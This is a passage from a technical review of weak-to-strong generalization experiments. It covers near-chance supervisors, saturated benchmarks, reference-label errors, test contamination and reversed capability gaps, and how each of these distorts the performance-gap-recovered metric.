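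The proof gives the exact point at which this starts to work. Let a model have n^p features, of which n^r are "favoured" ones that together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. A larger q + r means that the favoured features, which include the true direction, are fainter. The student becomes nearly perfect if

u > (q + r of the supervisor) − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

where everything after the minus sign refers to the student. If u is below that value, the student ends up guessing. Suppose the student has p = 2, r = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and the supervisor's q + r is 1.5. The boundary is then at u = 1.1. If the number of weak labels grows as n^1.05, the student stays at chance, and if it grows as n^1.2, the student approaches perfect accuracy. The supervisor is the same in both cases.

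The theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity, so it doesn't give the number of labels a real experiment needs. In simulations with n = 50, student accuracy rose gradually with m. The proof also puts an upper limit on the number of weak labels. Wu and Sahai expect students trained by gradient descent to imitate the supervisor once labels far outnumber features. Still, the theorem shows that a null result from a near-chance supervisor may reflect the number of labels.

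### Guessing on the hard items only

A supervisor can also be at chance on one kind of item and still teach the student to solve it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for artificial images made of three patches, two with clues to the correct answer and one with noise. Some images have two easy clues, some have two hard clues, and some have one of each. The supervisor is a linear network that scores each patch and adds up the scores. A hard clue can appear with either sign, and any weights that score one sign correctly score the other wrongly. The supervisor is therefore right on exactly half of the images that have only hard clues, however long it trains. The student has a nonlinear layer that can treat the two signs separately.

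The student learns the hard clues from images that contain both kinds of clue. The supervisor labels these images correctly because of the easy clue, so the student sees correct labels next to hard clues. It can then classify images that have only hard clues. The proof requires enough images with both kinds of clue. Without them, the student could not reliably learn anything about hard clues from the supervisor's labels.

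In a simulation, 30% of the images had only hard clues, and the supervisor scored 85.1%, almost exactly what it should get by guessing on those images and getting the rest right. The student finished close to the supervisor's accuracy with 75 weak labels and overtook the supervisor with 2,000. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fit the wrong labels.

Oh and colleagues also tried modified images of handwritten digits, with some digits dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard. The student's accuracy averaged 1.4 points below its supervisor's with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000, and 0.7 points above with 2,500. They interpret this as the rise and fall their theory predicts. But each figure is an average of only five runs, and at 500 labels the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. If the runs are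 independent, only the gain at 1,000 labels is clearly distinguishable from zero.

### What a near-chance score rules out

A student cannot learn a task from labels that are independent of the truth, given the items. Suppose the correct answers could be either one set or its exact opposite, and the weak labels are equally likely in both cases. Training on those labels produces the same students either way, and whatever a student gets right in one case, it gets wrong in the other. A better training method or more labels cannot change this. The student may still score well if it already knows the task from pretraining. Some students even improve under random feedback, but they do not learn the answers from it.

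An accuracy of 52% rules out much less. A pretrained student may already represent the task and need the labels only to choose between a few interpretations. If it has to choose between the right rule and its opposite, about 1,700 labels at 52% accuracy will favour the right one 95% of the time, provided the errors are random. A student that has to learn the rule from scratch could need hundreds of times as many of these labels as it would correct ones.

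A researcher can find out which situation applies by copying the random-flip experiment of Burns and colleagues. The researcher takes correct labels for the same items, flips them at random until their balanced accuracy matches the supervisor's, and trains the student on them. If this student also stays near chance, the label set was too small or too noisy for that student and training method, and the original null result is uninformative. If it does well, the supervisor's labels were accurate enough on average, and the original student failed because of which items the supervisor got wrong.

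### Fallback designs

The simplest remedy is a stronger supervisor, though this narrows the gap. When Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Qwen-1.8B, supervisor accuracy on BoolQ rose from 64.9% to 78.9%, and the PGR of plain fine-tuning rose from 4% to 18%. PGR hardly changed on SciQ and CosmosQA, so the weaker supervisor seems to have been a particular problem on BoolQ. But part of the rise in PGR on BoolQ came from the gap shrinking from 25 points to 11. The student's gain only went from 1.0 to 1.9 points, and if it had stayed at 1.0, the smaller gap would still have raised PGR to 9%. A stronger supervisor also makes the experiment less representative of people overseeing models far more capable than themselves.

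Using easier items raises the supervisor's accuracy without changing either model. But the conclusion then applies only to those items, and the ceiling model may score close to 100% on them.

More labels help if the errors are close to random, but the number needed rises steeply near chance. More labels can also do harm because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a student fitted to unlimited weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. Soft labels, which keep the supervisor's confidence, cost less than collecting more labels. In Wu and Sahai's binary setting, they change only the constants. They matter more with many classes, because weak labels that mark several classes as positive can succeed where the same number of correct single-class labels fail. But soft labels depend on the supervisor's probabilities being meaningful, and human supervisors seldom provide probabilities.

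Keeping only confident labels can help when a supervisor is right on a few items and labels the rest at random. Suppose it labels 10% of 10,000 items correctly with high confidence and the rest at random. Its overall accuracy is 55%, so by the earlier table all 10,000 labels together are worth about 100 correct ones, while the 1,000 confident labels alone are worth 1,000. In general, a fraction f of the labels is worth at most f of a fully correct set, and the whole set, with error rate e, is worth (1 − 2e)² of one. Keeping the top 5% therefore can't help once overall accuracy passes about 61%, and keeping the top 20% can't help beyond about 72%. This rough calculation treats errors as random, but it fits what Burns and colleagues found. On both language tasks and chess, keeping the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class helped when label accuracy was about 60% and stopped helping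 at around 70% to 80%.

Filtering also changes which questions the student sees. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers agreed most. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the filter tightened, student performance rose and then fell. The supervisor scored 74.8% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, well above chance, so the result shows the side effects of filtering but doesn't test whether filtering helps when the supervisor is guessing.

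Shi and colleagues recovered some of the questions lost to filtering by having the trained student answer them, keeping its most consistent answers, and retraining the original strong model on the combined set. On GSM8K with Llama 3 models, accuracy rose from 75.2% without filtering to 80.3% with it and 81.5% with the recovered questions. The last gain, 1.2 points, is too small to distinguish clearly from noise on 1,319 test items. Recovering the questions also requires a second round of training, and the student supplies some of the labels. Lang and colleagues likewise used the strong model's own answers wherever a classifier predicted that the model knew the answer. With GPT-2 as supervisor on BoolQ, their full method raised PGR from 4% to 15%, but training the classifier required correct labels from another dataset. In both designs, part of the gain comes from sources other than the weak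 supervisor.

In a chain of intermediate models, the weakest model labels data for a slightly stronger one, which then labels data for the next. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes for chess, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Under direct supervision, student accuracy levelled off as the gap between the models widened, but with the chain it kept rising. In preliminary tests, the chain brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling, where a wider gap had not lowered PGR. Each intermediate model adds a training run and needs more unlabelled data. A positive result is evidence for the chain as a whole, not for direct supervision by the weakest model. If the weakest model's labels are independent of the truth, every later model is trained on labels with the same problem.

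The remaining option is to train the student on correct labels for easy items only and test it on hard ones. This simulates a supervisor that is reliable up to some level of difficulty and gives no labels beyond it. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, with cut-offs between 800 and 1,300 on the Elo scale, which rates difficulty by how human players perform. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or above they did about as well as the same models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, adding harder training items generally raised accuracy, though large models trained only on easy items often did well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase and colleagues, 2024) was more optimistic, finding that models trained on easy questions often handle hard ones about as well as models trained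 on hard questions. Since every training label in this design is correct, it can't show whether a student would avoid copying a supervisor's mistakes.

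## Strong models already near the top of the scale

Researchers call a test saturated in three situations, and only two can make a null result uninformative. The table gives invented accuracies on 1,000 two-way items.

| Situation | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap left | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.5 |
| Every method reaches the ceiling | 70% | 89.6%, 89.8% and 90.1% with three methods | 90% | 0.98 to 1.005 |
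| Only the ceiling is near the top | 60% | 75% | 99% | 0.38 |

When the supervisor is also near the top, the gap nearly disappears. Here it is four items, or 0.4 points, less than its standard error of 0.5. The pair fails the gap test, and the PGR of 0.5 could as easily have been −1 or 2.

When every training method takes the student to the ceiling, weak supervision clearly works, but the experiment can't rank the methods. The best and worst students differ by half a point, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. A new method that appears to make no difference here may be much better or worse on a harder task.

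A high ceiling is harmless when the supervisor is far below it. Here the gap between them is 39 points. If weak supervision had failed, the student would have scored about 60% instead of 75%, a difference that is easy to detect with 1,000 items. The test doesn't show how much better the strong model might be on harder questions, but PGR doesn't depend on that.

A high score is therefore not in itself a reason to drop a dataset. Scores vary less by chance near the top of the scale. On 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.3 points at 99% accuracy and 1.4 points at 70%. A gap between 97% and 99% is 3.2 times its standard error, while a gap between 70% and 72% is about equal to its standard error.

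Published findings of saturation usually concern whether a test can still rank the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one whose top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score observed. Its example is Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. When the problems first appeared in 2021, the best model, a version of GPT-2, scored 6.9%. Math-500 could therefore still separate a weak supervisor from a strong ceiling, even though it can't rank frontier models.

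### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI encountered saturation in its replication with a small Qwen supervisor and a larger Llama student. It used 25 datasets: the original 22, a second version of SciQ (one version has supporting text and the other doesn't), and two additions. All models trained for three epochs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. EleutherAI chose when to stop training each student by its agreement with weak labels on separate items, without using correct labels.

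The four datasets that EleutherAI set aside as uninformative were OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and three of the four from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. Near-perfect scores on them are surprising for a supervisor with half a billion parameters. The tasks may be easy in this form, or the formatting may give the answers away. A researcher can check for this by training a model on the items with the questions removed. If it still scores well above chance, its score doesn't come from understanding the questions.

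PGR was above zero on all of the other 21 datasets. If each dataset had been equally likely to give a positive or negative PGR, the chance of 21 positives would be about one in two million. The datasets share one pair of models and aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

EleutherAI then tried to improve on ordinary weak-to-strong training, mostly without success:

- In strong-to-strong training, the student relabels its own training set and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.
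- Three changes to the training objective were not convincingly better than the standard one. These were the log-confidence loss (the confidence-strengthening term from the 2023 experiments), a gentler version called an entropy penalty, and a "confidence window" that trains the student only on items it is unsure about.
- Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. EleutherAI fitted them to the weak labels and used them to make predictions, to relabel the training data, and to remove the 10% of items on which they disagreed most with the supervisor. All three uses did worse than ordinary training overall, though the probes won on some datasets.

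The log-confidence loss came closest to helping. It beat the standard objective on 16 of 21 datasets, and 16 or more wins would happen by chance only 1.3% of the time. But two tests that also account for the size of each difference gave weaker evidence, with p = 0.135 on a one-sided paired t-test and p = 0.079 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The Wilcoxon result implies that the five losses were larger than most of the wins. EleutherAI also tried many methods, so one lucky result would not be surprising.

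The 21 datasets are good evidence that this pair of models generalises from weak labels on ordinary language tasks, but they can't show that the added methods fail in general. Burns and colleagues found that the log-confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and helped greatly when the gap in computing power was large. EleutherAI estimates that its own pair falls in the range where the loss had little effect.

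EleutherAI also suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, every method would reach the ceiling, and the null results would be little evidence about the methods. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, provide some evidence against this for three of the datasets, HellaSwag, Social IQa and CosmosQA. They used the same two models and varied a labelling budget, with a correct label costing ten times as much as a weak one. Llama 3 8B averaged 87% with about 4,000 correct labels, 77% with a mixture that was 90% weak, and 70% with up to 650 weak labels alone. There was plenty of room for improvement, but adding the log-confidence loss gave 86%, 76% and 69%. These one-point drops are probably noise, because the loss applied only to weak labels and the drop from 87% to 86%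 occurred without any.

Small test sets also limit the differences the replication can detect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) reused 19 of the datasets with EleutherAI's default limits, and its test sets ranged from 638 items for WiC, a task about word meanings, to 5,000. At 90% accuracy with independent errors, the smallest detectable difference between two methods is 4.7 points on 638 items and 1.7 points on 5,000.

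### Why a perfect model can score below 100%

The reference labels that researchers treat as correct contain mistakes, and some questions have no single right answer. On a two-way task, a perfect model loses every item with a wrong reference label and about half of the ambiguous ones. If a share m of the labels are wrong and a share a of the items are ambiguous, the highest attainable score is roughly

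1 − m − a/2

If a test has 3% wrong labels and another 4% ambiguous items, the highest score a model can expect is 95%, assuming it matches the label on half of the ambiguous items. A ceiling model that scores 95% on this test has no room to improve, although it appears to have five points left.

Random mistakes in the reference labels do little harm to PGR. If a model's true accuracy is p and a share m of the labels are flipped at random, its measured accuracy is

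(1 − m)·p + m·(1 − p) = m + (1 − 2m)·p

If a fraction m of the labels are wrong, every difference between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2m. PGR divides one difference by another, so this factor cancels. With 5% wrong labels, a gap of 20 points becomes 18, and PGR is unchanged, though slightly less precise.

Systematic label errors can bias PGR because a model trained on the reference labels may learn the annotators' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten standard test sets and found that higher-capacity models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models, and the corrected labels less often. In a weak-to-strong experiment, this would raise the ceiling more than the supervisor's score. If the supervisor scores 80%, the student 87% and the ceiling 94%, PGR is 0.5. If the ceiling model gained two more points by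 matching annotators' mistakes, the ceiling would rise to 96% and PGR would fall to 0.44.

To estimate how many benchmark items are flawed, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave samples from 15 older benchmarks to several frontier models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*). In the 14 text benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written and corrected the labels of 26 more, about 11% in total. The share of flawed questions ranged from zero in two logic tests to over a third in one reading-comprehension test. On four benchmarks, including the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, this share was higher than the error rate reported for frontier models. But the models still made real errors on the cleaned benchmarks, and on most tasks none of them scored 100%.

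These counts are a lower bound because the method misses a flawed question if every model gives the reference answer. Reviewers could estimate how many it missed by rechecking a random sample of the items on which all models agreed with the reference. In a weak-to-strong experiment, reviewers should also recheck the apparent errors of all three models without knowing which model gave which answer. Rechecking only the ceiling model's errors would favour it, because each corrected label could only raise its score.

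### Test items in the pretraining data

A strong model's pretraining data may include the test questions and their answers. Training on correct labels then helps the model reproduce those answers, so its ceiling measures memorization as well as ability. The effect on PGR depends on whether the student also reproduces those answers.

Suppose the strong model has already seen 20% of the test items. On the other 80%, the supervisor scores 70%, the student 74% and the ceiling model 80%, so the true PGR is 0.4. The supervisor, a smaller model, has memorised nothing and also scores 70% on the seen items, while the ceiling model gets them all right and scores 84% overall. If the student also recalls every seen answer, it scores 79.2% overall and PGR rises to 0.66. If weak labels don't prompt any recall, the student scores 74% on the seen items too, and PGR falls to 0.29. Contamination can therefore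 create an apparent failure as well as an apparent success.

Akhtar and colleagues report that Deng and colleagues tested for memorisation by hiding parts of real test questions and asking models to fill them in. GPT-4 and Claude did so with implausibly high accuracy. A researcher could run this test on both the weak and strong models, or compare their scores on items written before and after the strong model's training data was collected. Keeping a test private may not protect it from saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of their 60 were private.

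Burns and colleagues describe a broader problem they call pretraining leakage. Even if a model has never seen the test items, it has read many examples of competent people doing similar tasks. This may make its abilities easier to bring out than those of a future model whose knowledge goes beyond anything people have written.

### The original datasets in 2026

All 22 language datasets in the 2023 paper date from 2020 or earlier. Akhtar and colleagues included ten of them in their study, six by name and four as parts of the collections GLUE and SuperGLUE. They rated 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, including 54.5% of those more than five years old.

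These ratings depend heavily on how the saturation index counts benchmark items. The index compares the spread of the top five scores with the standard error of that spread, which it calculates using the square root of the number of items in place of the full count. Math-500 therefore counts as about 22 items and gets an index of 0.92, or "very high". Counting all 500 items would lower the index to 0.14, or "low". The ranking of benchmarks stays fairly stable under this change, but only 18% remain in the same category.

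No published table seems to give 2026 models' scores on all 22 datasets in the balanced two-way form that weak-to-strong experiments use. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, had scores that ranged from near perfect on four datasets to about 87% on three others, so small open models still have room to improve on some of them. For a frontier model with a weak supervisor, the more likely problem is that every reasonable method reaches the ceiling. In 2023, GPT-4 trained with the log-confidence loss already recovered nearly all of its ceiling performance on many datasets, even with the smallest supervisors.

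### Ways around a saturated test

The easiest response is to exclude the saturated datasets and list them. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) uses such a rule in a benchmark for improving the documentation of software tools. A stronger model could already use four of the 20 tools well without improved documentation, while a weaker model's costs on those four were between 4 and 18 times the ideal. Researchers therefore have to check saturation separately for each model. Leaving saturated datasets in would hardly affect pooled PGR, but it would dilute an average gain in points. If a method adds one point on 21 datasets and nothing on four saturated ones, its average gain across all 25 is 0.84 points.

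Harder or newer items give strong models room to improve, but they may reduce the supervisor's accuracy to chance. Selecting items because strong models fail them also raises the share of flawed questions. Suppose 2% of questions have wrong reference labels and a strong model misses 3% of the correctly labelled ones. If it gives the true answer to every mislabelled question, about 40% of its apparent failures will be labelling mistakes. A test built from those failures needs careful, expensive rechecking.

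A less capable student scores further from the top of the scale, but its results may not carry over to stronger models. A researcher who had tested only small students in 2023 would have rejected the log-confidence loss, which was the most effective method for large ones. Sometimes researchers have little choice but to use a weaker student. Mallen and Belrose wanted to find out when cheap weak labels are worth buying, but GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with only ten correct labels, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. They could therefore make the comparison only with the smaller Llama models.

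Another option is to score only the items that the supervisor gets wrong, since those are the only ones on which a student can improve on its supervisor. This introduces selection bias, because the supervisor scores zero on those items by construction, so any student that sometimes disagrees with it will appear to improve. Suppose a supervisor gets 970 of 1,000 items right, and a student copies its answers but reverses a random tenth of them. The student scores 10% on the supervisor's 30 errors, but it also reverses 97 correct answers, so its overall accuracy is 87.6%, compared with the supervisor's 97%. Wrong reference labels can also distort the score. If ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong, they could account for a third of the supervisor's apparent errors, and a student would lose marks for answering those items correctly. Researchers should always report the student's score on the remaining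 items as well. They can also select the items using the errors of a second supervisor, trained with a different seed, so that the first no longer scores zero automatically.

Changing the metric makes small differences easier to see but adds no information. Vendrow and colleagues report error counts because going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors. PGR, however, is the same whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rate. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), change PGR because they stretch the scale near 100%. With a supervisor at 90%, a student at 97% and a ceiling at 99%, PGR is 0.78 in accuracy and 0.53 in log-odds. Log-odds also magnify noise. On 1,000 items, the gap between supervisor and ceiling falls from 9.0 standard errors to 7.2. Log-odds are also undefined at 100%. Since the two scales can support different conclusions, the researcher should choose one before seeing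 the results.

Requiring consistent answers can separate models that look alike on single attempts. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simple prompts in 136 families, each containing an original prompt and three close variants. They sampled six answers to each prompt and estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but under this stricter rule they passed only 86% of families on average. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because errors tend to recur on the same prompts.

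The stricter score is noisier, but here the gap between the models grew by more than the noise did. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single tries and 11.9 points under the consistency rule. If we treat the models' errors as independent, these leads are about 1.9 and 3.0 standard errors, respectively.

Most of the effort goes into writing and checking the items. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and in their final audit they removed 115 of 251 families for problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. Repeated sampling doesn't help in many weak-to-strong experiments, because a model fine-tuned as a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so researchers would have to rely on variants of each item. The chance level also drops, since a model that guesses independently on each of four two-way variants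 passes only 6% of families. PGR would then measure how much of the strong model's reliability the student recovers, and a student could become more accurate without its PGR improving much.

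## No capability gap between supervisor and student

The gap between a supervisor and a strong model can disappear at any level of performance. If both score 72% after training on correct labels, the denominator of PGR is zero, even though both scores are above chance and not near the maximum. A student trained on the supervisor's labels will probably also score about 72%, whether or not weak supervision works.

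### Why a larger model may score no higher

Researchers usually choose the strong model because it is larger or does better on general benchmarks. It may still score no higher than the supervisor on a particular task, and the remedy depends on why.

On some tasks, larger models do no better than smaller ones. To check for this, a researcher can train several sizes of one model family on correct labels and plot their scores against size. If the line is flat, no pair from that family will have a gap, and the researcher needs a different task. If the line rises and then levels off, a smaller supervisor will restore the gap. Burns and colleagues plotted these scores for all 22 of their language datasets. On some, larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. Their confidence-strengthening loss tended to fail on these datasets, which makes sense if the strong model's own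 answers are no better than the supervisor's.

In other cases, larger models generally do better on the task, but the chosen strong model is bad at it. A model's ability depends on its pretraining data as well as its size. The GPT-4 family did well on chess puzzles partly because its pretraining data included chess games by players rated 1,800 or higher. A larger model that had seen no chess could easily do worse than a smaller one that had. If the two models come from different families, the researcher can add the strong model's score to the plot for the supervisor's family. If the line rises but the strong model falls below it, that model is the wrong choice for the task, and the researcher only needs to replace it.

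The supervisor may also have had more or better training data. In the standard design, the supervisor and the ceiling model train on different halves of the same dataset, so neither has an advantage. The supervisor gains one when a researcher downloads a model that its developer has already trained extensively. Shi and colleagues point out that the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B may outperform the pretrained Llama 3 70B, but not the fine-tuned 70B.

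The source of the training data can matter as much as the amount. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, strong reward models scored 5.22 points lower, on average, when they were trained on correct labels from a different dataset than when they were trained on correct labels from the test's own dataset. A supervisor trained on the test's dataset could therefore match a strong model trained on another dataset, even if the strong model would score five points higher with the same data. To check for this, the researcher can train the strong model on the same examples as the supervisor. Goel and colleagues trained their ceiling models this way, so differences in data can't explain the gap they found.

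### Ceilings that are too low

The remaining cause is a badly trained ceiling model, where the training run fails to bring out an ability the strong model has. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the same strong models on correct labels in two ways. A linear classifier on the models' internal activations averaged 72%, and fine-tuning the whole model averaged 82%. A supervisor that scored 75% would be three points above the first ceiling and seven below the second.

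This may have happened with HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Goel and colleagues dropped it because both their weak and their strong models scored poorly, often below 60% when chance was 50%. Their strong models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mallen and Belrose's Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size, averaged 87% across HellaSwag and two other datasets when trained on about 4,000 correct labels. If it had scored near 60% on HellaSwag, it would have needed almost perfect scores on the other two to reach that average. The models and training settings differed, but the low scores seem more likely to be due to the training or the format of the questions than to a lack of ability.

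To check the ceiling, a researcher can try several learning rates and training lengths, choose the best model on separate items with correct labels, and score only that model on the test. The largest model in a study is especially at risk of being left on default settings, because tuning it takes a lot of compute. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets.

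Prompting can test whether the ceiling is too low with less compute. On seven tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompts that contained either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models the five-example prompts were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. If a prompted model clearly beats its own fine-tuned ceiling, the ceiling is too low. If it doesn't, the ceiling could still be too low, because both methods may miss some of what the model can do.

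A ceiling that is too low but still above the supervisor makes weak supervision look better than it is. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 74% and a well-trained ceiling model 90%, so PGR is 0.2. If poor training lowers the ceiling to 78%, PGR rises to 0.5, and if it lowers the ceiling to 72%, PGR rises to 2.

Tuning only the ceiling model introduces the opposite bias, so the supervisor needs as much tuning. The student does too, although its settings have to be chosen without correct labels. Any extra training step the student receives should also go to the ceiling model. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. This step also improved models trained on correct labels, so they recomputed the ceiling with it included, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

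### Reversed gaps

When the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling model, PGR can be positive for a student that got worse. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.80, the ceiling model 0.76 and the student 0.78:

PGR = (0.78 − 0.80) / (0.76 − 0.80) = (−0.02) / (−0.04) = 0.5

The student is two points worse than its supervisor, but it appears to have recovered half the gap because the numerator and denominator are both negative and their signs cancel. The table gives every combination of signs, with invented scores.

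| Gap | Student's gain | PGR | Supervisor, student, ceiling | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive (0.5) | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | The student beat its supervisor |
| Positive | Zero | 0 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 | The student tied with its supervisor |
| Positive | Negative | Negative (−0.2) | 0.70, 0.68, 0.80 | The student did worse than its supervisor |
| Negative | Positive | Negative (−0.5) | 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 | The student beat both other models |
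| Negative | Zero | 0 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.76 | The student tied with its supervisor |
| Negative | Negative | Positive (0.5) | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 | The student did worse than its supervisor |
| Zero | Any | Undefined | 0.80, 0.82, 0.80 | Only the gain has a meaning |

Chance alone can reverse a small gap. If the true gap is two points and its standard error is also about two points, as in the earlier narrow-gap example, the measured gap will be negative about one time in six. The resulting PGR of 0.5 is then included in a median over many datasets as if it were a success, and the published figure doesn't show the mistake. Researchers should report all three raw scores for every dataset and leave out PGR wherever the measured gap is zero or negative. The student's gain or loss in points is still meaningful in those cases.

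The supervisor can also appear stronger than the student when someone uses the untrained strong model in place of a ceiling. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor was on average 4.1 points more accurate than the strong model before its training, but 7.1 points less accurate than the strong model trained on correct labels. Comparing the supervisor with the untrained model would have made it look as if these pairs had no gap to recover.

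*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) includes a more extreme case. The scores are average win rates on two tests of chat ability, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The weak model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 37.8 after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The strong model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 35.2 without such training and 35.9 after plain fine-tuning on the weak model's replies. There was no ceiling run, but using 35.2 as the ceiling would give a PGR of 0.73 for a student that had barely changed and was still worse than its supervisor.

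The paper's own method raised the same strong model's score to 52.7. The method chooses words that the weak model's preference training made more likely, trains the strong model on the resulting replies, and then trains it to prefer those replies to its own. With 35.2 as the ceiling, this much better student would have a PGR of −5.7. The strong model had far more ability than its starting score indicated.

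### Whether equal accuracy leaves nothing to gain

A student could gain from a supervisor's labels even if the supervisor and a well-trained ceiling model have the same accuracy, because the two can make different mistakes. Suppose each scores 75%. If they miss the same items, at least one of them is right on 75% of the test. That share rises to 94% if their errors are independent, and to 100% if their errors never overlap. In principle, a student that learned when to rely on each of them could approach those figures.

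Goel and colleagues built their measure of similarity on an earlier one called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models with independent errors that each score 75% are both right or both wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of items. If the observed figure is 80%, k is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47. On a two-way task, the models then give different answers on 20% of items, and each is right on half of those. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also uses the models' probabilities. A value of zero means that the errors overlap no more than chance would predict.

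Across the 12 model pairs and 15 tasks that Goel and colleagues tested, students improved more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement over the student's initial accuracy was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the initial student, so much of the original correlation, but not all of it, reflected how much more accurate the supervisor was.

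That remaining relationship may not be causal. Similarity varied mostly between tasks and hardly at all between model pairs, so some other property of the tasks could explain the relationship. Goel and colleagues also removed three weaker supervisors after finding that, on some tasks, they were less accurate than the initial student and made it worse. The average gap was 7.1 points, so the study doesn't directly test pairs without a gap.

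Different errors are also weaker evidence of different knowledge than they seem. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on a different random half of the data, about 11% of predictions changed. On a two-way task with stable accuracy, about half of those changes turn a wrong answer into a right one. A second copy of the ceiling model would therefore be right where the first was wrong on roughly 5% of all test items. By Goel and colleagues' averages, the supervisors were right where the ceiling model was wrong on only 2.9% of all test items, so those items alone don't show that the supervisors knew anything the strong models didn't. To show that they did, a researcher should train a second ceiling model and check that the supervisor corrects more of the first one's errors than the second one does.

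The student's behaviour on its training items is better evidence that it can learn from the supervisor. On items that only the supervisor got right, the student was correct 59% of the time in training and 42% on the test. On items that only the ceiling model got right, the figures were 56% and 72%. The student learned many of the supervisor's correct answers, but on new questions it tended to rely on its existing knowledge.

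### When an equal can still teach

Theory gives a clearer answer, at least for simple models. Li and Cai analyse a linear student that finds the best fit it can represent, with squared error as the score. They split the supervisor's error into a part I that the student inherits because it can represent it, and a part F that training filters out. The ceiling model's error A comes from whatever the student can't represent about the correct answers. The three errors are

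- supervisor: I + F
- student: I + A
- ceiling: A

This kind of student beats its supervisor if F is greater than A. If there is no capability gap, A equals I + F, so F can't be greater than A. The student then does worse than the supervisor by I, the amount of error it inherits, and ties only if it inherits none.

A related theorem does not predict a gain for a pair without a capability gap. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows for regression that a student can beat its supervisor by at least the size of their disagreement. The squared-error version assumes that A is zero, so the student's gain is F, which is also how far it disagrees with the supervisor. But if the ceiling model makes no errors, a supervisor that equals it makes none either, and the student has nothing to improve on.

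The conclusion changes if the student doesn't fit its labels exactly. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, pulls a model's predictions towards zero. Suppose that it halves them and that the correct answer is 1. The ceiling model predicts 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A supervisor that predicts 1.5 also has an error of 0.25, so there is no gap. But a student trained on the supervisor's answer predicts 0.75, with an error of 0.0625, a quarter of either. The supervisor's overestimate partly cancels the student's underestimate. (Li and Cai's own example uses a supervisor that predicts 2, which makes the student exactly right.)

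A limited number of labels can have a similar effect without regularisation. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model. The supervisor trains on n noisy ground-truth labels and then labels m new inputs for the student. Both models have more parameters than training examples and use the smallest weights that fit their labels exactly.

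A student trained on m examples learns the supervisor's predictions along only m directions in the space of possible weights. If the supervisor's errors lie mostly in the other directions, the student ends up more accurate than the supervisor. The student needs enough labels to learn the signal, but not so many that it also learns the noise. The useful range of m depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. It can be a single interval, two separate intervals, or every value of m below the number of parameters.

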